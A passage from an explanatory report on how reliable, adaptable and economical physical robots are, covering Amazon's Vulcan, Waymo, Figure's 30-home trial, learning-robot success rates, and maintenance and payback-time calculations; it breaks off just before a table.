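A success rate also depends on the share of jobs the robot declines, and means little without that figure. Vulcan skips picks that look risky, such as an item underneath others or one with only a narrow edge facing out. Amazon could probably raise the 91% by making it skip more picks, but people would then have to do more of the picking.

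These results are almost two years old and come from a first trial, so Vulcan has probably improved. Amazon hasn't published an equally detailed record since.

### What a failure costs

Most of Vulcan's failed extractions did no harm. In 308 cases the robot simply didn't get the item out. In 121 it pulled out more than one item, and someone had to put the extras back. It took the wrong item 16 times, for example when a shelf held black and white versions of the same earphones. It dropped something outside its conveyor 20 times and damaged goods seven times, or about once in 740 attempts. (These add up to 472 rather than 467, perhaps because a few picks went wrong in two ways.)

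Even a harmless failure sends the whole shelving unit on an extra trip to a person. If a station received 200 requests an hour and completed 71.5% of them, it could cause up to 57 of these trips every hour. Park and colleagues therefore want a better filter, so that more of the requests the robot would fail go straight to a person without the extra trip.

The arm that puts products into the same shelves shows that some failures waste little time. For *Stow* (2025), human observers sorted 100,000 attempts into four outcomes: a success, an unproductive cycle in which the item stays safely in the gripper for another try, an item on the floor, and damage. According to BTW Media, the success rate was a little over 85%, but the robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, against 243 for people on the same floor. The robots could hardly have come so close to the human rate if most failures had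 taken more than a few seconds.

An item on the floor is more serious because other robots drive there. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon on fallen products and broken-down robots. Before employees can safely go in, they may have to close off a much larger area than the affected one, which can block busy lanes and leave people at other stations with nothing to do.

A robot with a higher success rate can be worth less if its failures take longer to fix. Suppose two robots each attempt 600 picks per hour of running time. The first succeeds 90% of the time and moves straight on after a missed pick, so it delivers 540 items an hour. The second succeeds 99% of the time, but each failure jams the line for ten minutes. Its six failures per 600 picks stop the line for an hour, so it takes two hours to deliver 594 items, an average of 297 an hour.

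It is sometimes easier to limit the consequences of failures than to make them rarer. Early versions of Vulcan pulled items out so fast that some fell to the floor. The team considered a gripper with fingers and gentler motions, but built a conveyor that rises to just below the shelf and catches whatever comes out. The robot no longer has to hold the item for long, and the change also made picking faster.

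Injuries to people differ from other failures because one can be enough to end a project. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, ran a regular service in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Amazon avoids most of this risk with Vulcan by keeping people out of the area where the robot works, according to Epoch AI. A household robot can't be kept away from people, so it would need to be much safer than Vulcan even if it did the same job.

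### Brooks's rule

Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots through another of his companies. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, he uses almost five decades of experience to derive a rule for how long it takes to make robots reliable. After a lab demonstrates a task, engineers need at least ten years of steady improvement before a robot can do it at low cost and succeed 99.9% of the time. Each further nine (99.99%, then 99.999%) takes another ten years, so the failure rate halves about every three years once a robot reaches 99.9%.

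Brooks's explanation is that graduate students in a lab will do everything they can to get the robot through a demonstration, and customers don't have that help. Engineers need time to find out how a new method fails in the real world and then to build in a defence against each kind of failure.

The arithmetic of testing partly supports Brooks's rule of ten years per nine. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer, so engineers need ten times as many attempts to find the ones that remain. But the number of years this takes depends on how quickly robots can make those attempts. A thousand robots that share their records can find rare failures far sooner than one robot can, so the time per nine could shrink as fleets grow. The rule is also based on one person's experience rather than fitted to data, and Brooks described the delay differently in an earlier interview published by Luckbox,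 where he said it takes 30 years to get from a lab demonstration to a practical product.

Warehouse picking fits the rule fairly well so far. In 2015, 26 teams entered robots in a competition to pick products from an Amazon shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could pick about 400 an hour. Two years later, the winner of the successor competition succeeded in 72% of its grasps, and half of the items were unfamiliar until shortly before the run. In early 2025, ten years after the first competition, Vulcan still succeeded in 91% of attempts, though its job was much harder because it handled millions of different products in crowded bins.

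But Amazon deployed Vulcan before its success rate reached 99.9%. Brooks writes about customers who must be able to assume the robot will work every time, but a warehouse with people at the next station doesn't need that.

### The test of driverless taxis

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a robot going from demonstration to everyday use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. The public began to see the idea as practical only in 2007, after a race for driverless cars through a mock city. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). With about 51,000 rides a day, a 99.9% success rate per ride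 would still mean about 51 failed rides daily.

Waymo's safety record is very good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and counted crashes differently. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures apply only to the urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

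Figures like these take a lot of driving to establish. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the roads in Waymo's comparison. Even a car with no such crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles before we could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

Waymo's record supports Brooks's broader point that going from demonstration to product can take decades, but it can't confirm his rule of ten years per nine. Counting from 1987, the rule gives 99.9% in 1997 and 99.9999% in 2027, and Waymo's cars now complete about 99.9999% of miles without an injury. However, this match depends on counting miles, and counting by trip or by minute would give a different number of nines. Human drivers also complete more than 99.999% of miles without an injury, so the high number of nines partly reflects how rare such crashes are.

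Crashes are only one kind of failure. Brooks expects the rate of human interventions to decide whether driverless taxis become profitable, and Waymo's cars still get human help. Remote staff can tell a car to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Waymo would have far fewer nines of reliability if each of these interventions counted as a failure.

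A single cause can make a whole fleet of robots fail together, and a company that hires only enough helpers for the average number of failures will then have too few. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked busy intersections.

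A driving mistake can kill, so self-driving cars had to be more reliable than packing robots need to be before anyone would let them operate alone. But a car can usually slow down or stop when it is uncertain, before it touches anything. A robot hand has to touch objects to do its job, and it may detect a mistake only when an object is already falling.

### Learning robots that report 99% or more

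Recent learning systems are the strongest evidence that Brooks's timetable is too slow. In November 2025, Generalist's GEN-0 model succeeded 50% of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners and 81% of the time at folding boxes. Five months later, GEN-1 reached 99% on both. Across the company's tests, the average failure rate fell 36-fold. At Brooks's pace of one nine per decade, that improvement would have taken more than 15 years.

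The rule, however, covers only how long a robot takes to reach 99.9% and beyond in customers' hands, not how long it should take to reach 99%. Generalist's longest runs help show how close GEN-1 has come. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human intervention, which is compatible with needing help up to 3.4% of the time. A run of more than 200 robot vacuums lowers that limit to about 1.5%, and its best run, more than 1,800 rounds of packing blocks, lowers it to about 0.17%. A robot that needed help in 1% of rounds would almost never manage 1,800 in a row, so GEN-1 must be far better than 99% on this task, and it may already be at 99.9%. But the company chose which runs to show, and packing blocks is an easy task. Generalist itself says that some jobs would need higher success rates than GEN-1 achieves.

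*RL-100* (2025) reports an even better record, with 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. The system learns from a small number of human demonstrations and then improves through practice. Its eight tasks include folding a towel with two arms, pouring, unscrewing and making juice. A thousand successes on a single task would show a failure rate below 0.3%. But if the trials were split evenly, each task had only 125, and its failure rate could still be as high as 2.4%. *RL-100* describes the system as more reliable than humans and ready for deployment, but 125 trials per task are too few to establish that.

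CATL and DYNA also report success rates of about 99%, each for a single narrow job. But *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes learned robot software in general as well short of human reliability, and its failures in real use as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible.

On narrow tasks, robots now get from a first demonstration to 99% success in months, much faster than Brooks's experience would suggest. We don't yet know whether they will reach 99.9% and beyond as quickly. We could find out for a given task from a log like Vulcan's, if it covered several thousand attempts at a customer's site, with changing goods, and counted every job the robot declined.

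## Why do robots struggle with new objects and new places?

A robot's measured success rate applies only to the objects and places used in the test. A robot that folds one laundry's towels almost perfectly may fumble a thicker towel on a lower table. Robots that only move around have coped with unfamiliar places much better than robots that handle objects, mostly because handling requires contact.

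### What happens when a hand touches something

Robots can tolerate larger errors when navigating than when handling objects, because a robot crossing a room tries not to touch anything. Picking something up requires contact, and small differences can then determine whether the robot succeeds.

When a gripper with two fingers lifts a bottle of mass m, each finger presses inwards with a force N, and friction lets it hold up a weight of at most μN, where μ depends on the two surfaces. The bottle stays in the grip only if 2μN ≥ mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a one-kilogram bottle and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 9.8 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger needs at least 24.5 newtons, which would crush a paper cup. A camera can't measure μ, but people can feel the bottle start to slip and squeeze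 harder before it falls.

Errors in position also create forces on contact. If a stiff arm brings a plug down a millimetre to one side of its socket, the plug hits the rim, and pushing harder only jams it. Figure's humanoid was allowed 5 millimetres of error at BMW, which would be far too much for a USB port.

Soft objects such as a crumpled towel are also hard to handle because no short list of numbers can describe their shape, which changes with every pull. For a rigid box, six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it faces. The robot also often can't see what it is doing, because its own hand blocks the camera at the moment of contact, and in a full drawer other objects hide most of the one it is reaching for.

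Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that even he misjudges which robot feats are impressive, and that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. Moving around seems to take less specialised training data than handling objects. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate cluttered rooms from only video of people, but Figure still trains its robots separately on each household task that involves handling objects.

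### Rooms arranged for robots

The owner of a warehouse or factory can remove most of the variation before the robot starts work. Besides using the welding fixture, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage for Figure's humanoid (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

Robots can learn the remaining variation piece by piece if there isn't too much of it. Understanding AI visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China where a robot from the company Galbot takes boxes off a shelf and puts them in a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations are twice as fast. Galbot has to train the robot for five minutes on each product the warehouse adds. That is easy for a warehouse that adds a few products a week, but a million products would take more than nine years of non-stop training.

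According to Understanding AI, nearly every humanoid deployment involves a job that varies too much for conventional automation, but not so much that current AI fails at it.

Nobody can keep a home arranged this way for long. Epoch AI points out that owners wouldn't want to retrain a robot each time they bought new pans or a different duvet, or moved the furniture. Even familiar objects turn up in unfamiliar states, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with dried food on it. Owners who kept the house tidy enough for the robot would be doing one of the main jobs they want it to do.

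On a building site, the work changes the surroundings. A new wall can block a robot's route, and the ground can turn to mud. Most of the construction robots that Epoch AI found in use do one specialised step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

### Some changes are harder than others

A few years ago, a change in the lighting could make a robot demonstration fail. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, told Understanding AI that coping with a new background is now "basically solved", at least at his company. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist showed a robot taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. The robot had not been trained in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists called it the most impressive demonstration there.

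Some changes are still difficult. Florence gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip but may not know what to do with one that has buckles. The robot has to move differently for the new backpack, whereas it only has to ignore new wallpaper.

A robot may also succeed because it has memorised a detail that would be different in a new place. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the robot had trained on that particular lock.

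### Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most detailed public evidence on transfer to homes comes from a trial of Helix 2.5, Figure's model for humanoid robots. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), said on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks in them without any new training. He also posted four hours of footage.

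PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the trial, explains how Figure kept the test separate from the training. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It bought the toys, towels and bedding separately, used an AI model to look for overlap with the task training data, and then had people check the result. The robots worked with the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. People scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds in no fixed pattern.

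However, the robot had learned all three tasks elsewhere. Figure first trained a shared model on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, then adapted a separate copy to each task. Figure used each copy unchanged in all 30 homes. For comparison, Figure gave the same task training to models that started from random settings instead of being trained on Index first.

| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
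|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and upper duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but the counts come to 8.3%.)

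This is a strict test. The robot got no credit for a partly finished job, and Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety or the robot ran out of time. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was also blind, which presumably means the people scoring an attempt didn't know which model was in control.

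Each task has many steps, so the robot's success rate on each step was much higher than on the whole task. If every toy had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate over 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, compared with about 81% for the model without Index. The same calculation for towels gives 54% per towel without Index and 89% with it. These improvements are large, but smaller than the rise from 8% to 56%.

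The comparison also slightly favors Index, because the model it was compared with started from random settings and learned only the task. Companies rarely build robots that way any more. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model that had already learned from images and text. The trial therefore shows that broad training helps a great deal, but not that Figure's videos help more than other broad data would.

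The homes may have been fairly easy. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026), a Chinese article on the trial, says they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The robot succeeded at least sometimes in all 30, but a rented home in one region of California probably has less on the floor than a home with three children. Fourteen attempts per home with each model are also too few to tell which features of a home caused trouble.

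### Did the robot fail because the homes were new?

Figure's competitors saw the same numbers as a failure. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that Figure's robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, defines generalisation as working in a new place every time, and he takes the 44% failure rate as proof that robots which learn by imitation can't generalise.

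Zhao is right that 56% is too low for a product. Epoch AI estimates that a home robot would need to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability to open up a large market. Sunday's own model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each attempt was a single garment, so that rate isn't directly comparable to Figure's 62% for four towels, but at 99.1% a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. The result would mean more if Sunday repeated it in 30 homes that its robot had never entered.

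Ensslen's argument has a gap, because a robot can fail in a new home for reasons unrelated to the home being new. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though every home was unfamiliar. If so, Helix 02 failed about as often in a place it had trained on as Helix 2.5 did in new homes. Much of the 44% may therefore be ordinary unreliability rather than a failure of transfer. To separate the two, Figure would have to run Helix 2.5 in homes where it had trained and see how much the success rate rose.

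### New homes, new tasks and a new body

More than a year earlier, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had described a wheeled robot with arms that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, following instructions such as to put the dishes in the sink. The company acknowledged that the results were far from perfect.

Physical Intelligence's later model, *π0.7* (2026), attempted the harder problem of carrying out tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it. Researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. The closest matches they later found in the training data were two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some data from another robot arm. Given only the instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

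The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the robot succeeded. In one early air-fryer experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. So the robot could already make the necessary movements but lacked a good explanation of what to do next. A language model could plausibly supply that. Physical Intelligence used the coaching to train a second model that gives the step-by-step instructions without a person.

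The same robot model also transferred a skill to a different body. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, then ran the model on a pair of much larger industrial arms that had never folded anything. The model folded T-shirts consistently, even though the larger arms are heavy and have imprecise grippers, so the small robot's movements wouldn't work on them.

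Physical Intelligence chose these striking examples itself. The Toyota Research Institute tested broad training more systematically, in a study that Epoch AI describes. It compared a broadly trained model, adapted to each task, with specialist models trained on one task each. Across 1,800 attempts by real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Broad training also helped in Figure's trial, so the evidence for it doesn't come from just one company. The robots' reliability in ordinary homes is much less certain, because the developers choose the test homes and score the attempts themselves.

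### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had a reason to record robot movements on that scale, so robotics companies have to produce most of their training data themselves.

The most direct way to collect training data is to record teleoperated robots, but every hour of data takes an hour of someone's time and an hour of a robot's. The recordings also tend to show the same few rooms. Wearable cameras, like those in BMW's test with mimic robotics, let people record without a robot.

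Figure has taken this much further by paying the public. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in 108 countries have used its app to upload more than 16 million videos of themselves cooking, cleaning and working, and have been paid a total of $15 million, or less than a dollar per video. Every 1,000 hours of footage covers 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video per second, or 43,200 hours a day. Recording that much by teleoperation would take 5,400 robots and 5,400 operators, each working an eight-hour shift. Figure filters out poor, fraudulent and repetitive uploads.

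A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and a robot's hand differs from a human one. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that models can learn from human video despite these problems only after they have trained on a wide enough range of robots, tasks and scenes. Human video then nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human data. This finding is hard to reconcile with Helix 2.5, whose broad training included no robot data. Index may be large enough to make robot data unnecessary, or a humanoid's body may be similar enough to a person's.

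Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and every doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. 极客公园 reports that the first three results predicted the fourth very closely. Figure calls this a *scaling law*, a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing power. But four results are few for establishing such a relationship, and a lower prediction error doesn't translate into a known improvement at tasks such as folding towels. Figure hasn't shown that the success rate in new homes would rise as smoothly.

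Simulation can produce practice faster than any fleet of robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data and from practice in about 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Simulators model rigid limbs on a hard floor better than they model a sleeve catching on a thumb, which may be one reason dancing robots arrived before reliable laundry robots.

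Robots can also learn from their own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a reinforcement learning method in which the robot tries a task repeatedly and training favours what worked. For its π0.7 model, the company labelled recordings by speed and quality so that the model could learn from slow or clumsy attempts without copying their faults. When the robot is working, the model is instructed to produce a fast, high-quality attempt. This single model matched or beat the specialist models trained through practice at laundry, espresso-making and box-building.

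These remedies need less and less data for each new task. Besides Generalist, the startup Skild AI now says its model can learn a task lasting up to ten minutes from one video, Understanding AI reports. If that holds up outside the companies' own tests, the data shortage will matter less for teaching new tasks, though robots may still need a lot of practice to do them reliably.

### Is the brain or the body the bottleneck?

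More data improves only the software that controls a robot. How much this can achieve depends on how good the robot's body already is.

Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Damon Binder think control is the main bottleneck. They argue that people already do skilled work with teleoperated machines, so the machines must be good enough but lack an AI that can control them as well as a person can. Surgeons, for example, have operated through remote-controlled arms for more than two decades, and for most of that time the arms gave them no sense of touch.

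Rodney Brooks places much more importance on the body, especially touch. He argues that human dexterity depends on information from the skin that robots mostly lack and that video can't teach. People with numb fingers, for example, struggle to do up a button. Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, calls manipulation software the biggest barrier but also lists durability as a problem. It describes making legged robots safe as a set of engineering challenges "that don't necessarily benefit from quicker AI progress."

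Several commercial robots support Cotra and Binder, because each did more with a better controller, human or artificial. Tesla's Optimus could serve drinks with a person in control but not alone, so the hardware was good enough for that job. Weave's laundry robot finishes loads with help from remote staff. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer whose order-packing robots became faster and more reliable with each new AI model, which left less work for the customer's remote intervention team.

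But people are often slow when they work through a robot. In the recordings for the sock task mentioned earlier, Physical Intelligence's operators averaged one success every 2.7 minutes. A person can turn a sock inside out by hand in a few seconds. A robot that only copied these operators would be slow too, however well it copied them.

A robot's body also limits how long an operator can work. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that makes a humanoid copy a person's whole-body movements. It worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. Operators of Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now get 5 to 15 minutes of work before a 10-minute rest, according to an estimate quoted by Understanding AI. The robot would then work between a third and three-fifths of the time. This problem may be specific to cheap humanoids,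 and an arm bolted to the floor has fewer such problems.

Poor results under teleoperation don't prove that the robot's body is at fault, though. The operator sees through cameras, usually can't feel what the robot touches, and has to translate human arm movements into those of a different arm. An AI can read the robot's sensors directly and doesn't need to translate from a human arm. The robot's body can therefore do at least as much as a person achieves through it.

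In its laundry experiment, Physical Intelligence asked the people who had recorded the original folding data, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, to fold laundry with the large industrial arms for the first time. The AI model, also new to this task on those arms, matched their success rate. The operators would probably have improved with practice, so the experiment doesn't show the best the arms can do.

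Surgeons using robot arms can do very fine work without a sense of touch, but the arms have purpose-made instruments, and a team prepares the patient and the room. These conditions are closer to a well-arranged factory than to a kitchen. Figure's experience with general-purpose hands gives Brooks some support. The company says that touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms let Helix 02 do things it couldn't do before, such as picking out individual pills. But Figure changed the software at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the sensors. Helix 2.5 is some evidence against Brooks, because it improved enormously after training on videos that contain no touch information. However, toys, towels and duvets tolerate imprecise handling, so a trial with buttons, cables and jar lids would test his argument better.

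Control also includes deciding what to do over a long job. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of its past actions by compressing them into text, but rebuilding an engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, the president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and that general-purpose AI companies will solve planning. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from physical tasks, since people often change their plan because of something they notice while doing the physical work.

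### What would happen if AI control improved sharply?

General-purpose models are already improving quickly. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6's control of robots has raised expectations in the industry, more because the model can try something, detect that it has failed, and change its approach than because of its speed or stability.

If Cotra and Binder are right, a much better AI would make existing robots much more useful, perhaps within months, because most of the change could arrive as a software update. Arms that now pack boxes could handle cables or cook, remote helpers would have little left to do, and the number of robots would become the main limit. The same AI would soon be limited by the hardware if Brooks is right. Robots would get better at handling towels and boxes but would stay slow or clumsy at jobs that depend on touch until engineers had designed better hands and skin and spent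 years making them durable.

The evidence so far fits Cotra and Binder's view better on which jobs robots can do, and the view of Brooks and Understanding AI better on how fast and how long robots can do them. A sudden improvement in control would therefore probably expand the range of tasks and places robots can handle more than it would raise each robot's output. Figure could test this by repeating its 30-home trial with a better model and the same robot. If whole-task success rose from 56% to above 90%, the robot's body had not been limiting it on those tasks.

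## What does a working robot cost to run and maintain?

A robot that can do a job also has to do it for less than a person would, and its purchase price is only part of the cost. Someone also has to install it in the building, keep it charged and repaired, and help it when it gets stuck, and a demonstration video doesn't show any of this work.

### Getting a robot ready to work

The buyer first needs a gripper that suits the product, and often a fixture or conveyor that presents each item the same way. The robot also needs power, a reliable network and a link to the software that tracks orders. Tinelli argues in *Capability vs. Deployability* that wiring and changes to a building's layout will remain a bottleneck, often even for humanoids, however good the models become. A robot may work without those changes, but too slowly to be worth buying.

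Some problems appear only on site. In *Where do robot arm specs usually break down in real deployments?*, an engineer on the Open Robotics forum lists likely reasons why an arm with good specifications struggles in practice. For example, the gripper's weight uses up part of the load the arm can carry, the motors may overheat when they run all day, and a speed that is safe around people may be too slow for the production line.

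A robot can be set up quickly for a narrow job. IIoT World reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT fitted its G2 robot into a tablet-testing line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in 36 hours. Agility Robotics charges customers $20,000 to $25,000 to deploy Digit, its humanoid for carrying plastic bins, according to an article on the company's first public accounts (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

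Safety can limit where a robot works. Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst said the company had learned from its deployments that safety is "the biggest blocker to adoption" (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*). Agility's Digit robot has so far needed fenced work areas, and the company is designing the next version to work outside them. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* argues that robots working close to people need several layers of protection, such as proximity sensors and force limits, and a certification process that tests them.

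Changing products adds further costs. Galbot's retraining takes only five minutes per product, but if the new product needs a different gripper or shelf, the customer has to repeat some of the installation work.

Running costs also include the people who help the robot. Physical Intelligence reports 96.4% autonomy for Ultra's packing robot. If that is a share of time, each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, so one helper could look after at most 27 robots, and only if no two ever needed help at once. With 14 robots, the helper would already be busy half the time. Remote help also needs a connection with very little delay, and Tinelli warns that relying on such help damages the economics of a deployment.

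### Batteries, joints and downtime

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey. Sacra reports that Digit runs for two to three hours under heavy use and up to eight under lighter use. Demaitre gives about 22 hours "on a charge" for the next version of Digit, but that is probably a daily total that includes recharging. A robot that has to charge for an hour after every two hours of work can work at most 112 hours a week.

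The Walker S2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company UBTech, changes its own battery and can therefore work almost continuously, according to MERICS, a think tank that studies China. An arm bolted to the floor can run on mains power instead.

Wear is harder to avoid. Each joint of a humanoid has an *actuator*, which combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and electronics. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites an estimate that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. It notes that no manufacturer has published several years of data on how actuators wear in use.

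The available totals of operating hours are too small to fill this gap. Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total at nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering estimates that 40 to 150 Digits are in service, so each would have averaged about 430 to 1,600 hours, less than the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year.

Robots with more joints have more parts that can fail. A teardown published by Robohub shows that a Kiva drive unit, the low robot that carries Amazon's shelving, moves using three motors, two for the wheels and one for the lifter. A humanoid has dozens of joints. Suppose each motor or joint fails once every 20,000 hours on average, independently of the others. A machine with three would break down about every 6,700 hours, and one with 30 about every 670. If both worked 112 hours a week, the first would average more than a year between failures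 and the second about six weeks.

*Availability*, the share of scheduled time in which a robot is fit to work, depends on how long repairs take as well as on how often it fails:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

If each repair takes a robot out of service for 32 scheduled hours, or two 16-hour days, the three-joint machine is available 99.5% of the time and the 30-joint one 95.4%. Tinelli says a supplier should be able to promise 99.5%. To reach that level, the 30-joint robot would have to be working again within about three hours and 20 minutes of each failure, so the customer would probably need a technician and spare joints on site.

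Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask how many hours a robot works between unplanned interventions, because companies don't like to volunteer the figure. Timothy B. Lee similarly argues in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, that a robot wouldn't make economic sense if it had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

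Even simple robots need regular maintenance. Amazon describes technicians who run diagnostic tests on its mobile robots, clean their camera lenses and replace their wheels. BTW Media points out that a fleet the size of Amazon's also depends on chargers, spare parts, wireless coverage and prepared floors at more than 300 sites.

### How fast do the robots work?

In January 2026, UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The company is aiming for 80%. It argues that this could be enough because robots take no breaks or holidays, as TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports.

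A Figure humanoid now moves components from containers into trolleys at BMW's Spartanburg plant. BMW's vice president for logistics, Ulrich Wieland, said in August 2026 that such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

Mistakes reduce output further. Two Xiaomi humanoids installed nuts on the company's own car line in 76-second cycles, with a 90.2% success rate over three hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. Each robot had time for about 142 cycles, of which about 14 would have failed.

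AGIBOT's tablet-testing robot has much better figures, with a success rate above 99.9%, a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds and an output of 310 tablets an hour. But a robot handling one tablet every 20 seconds would test only 180 an hour, so the 310 figure probably reflects two tablets per cycle or more than one robot. IIoT World doesn't compare the cycle time or the hourly output with a worker's pace. The success rate does show that a learning robot can be reliable at a well-arranged station.

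### How long does a robot take to pay for itself?

*Payback time* is how long a robot takes to save as much money as it cost to buy and install. In weeks, it is:

payback time = C ÷ (H × v × w − H × s ÷ n − m × C ÷ 52)

- C is the installed cost.
- H is the number of hours the robot works each week.
- v is its useful output per hour as a share of a worker's.
- w is the hourly cost of that worker.
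- s is the hourly cost of a supervisor who looks after n robots.
- m is yearly maintenance as a share of the installed cost.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an idealised example in which a $30,000 robot works round the clock, as fast as a person who costs $30 an hour, with no supervisor or maintenance costs. It saves 168 × $30 = $5,040 a week, so it pays for itself in just under six weeks.

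This robot does the work of about four full-time employees. If the buyer had only one 40-hour-a-week job for it, the robot would pay for itself in 25 weeks.

In a less idealized but still illustrative example, a robot costs $90,000 installed and works at half human speed for 112 hours a week. It shares a $30-an-hour supervisor with four other robots, and its yearly maintenance costs 15% of its installed price.

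- Its work is worth 112 × 0.5 × $30 = $1,680 a week.
- Its share of the supervisor costs 112 × $30 ÷ 5 = $672 a week.
- Maintenance costs $13,500 a year, or about $260 a week.

That leaves about $748 a week, so recovering the $90,000 price takes about 120 weeks, or 2.3 years. The higher price, lower speed and shorter hours multiply the payback time by nine (3 × 2 × 1.5), to 54 weeks. The supervisor and maintenance then more than double it, because they use up 55% of what the robot saves.

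The table shows what happens if one assumption at a time goes back to Binder's value.

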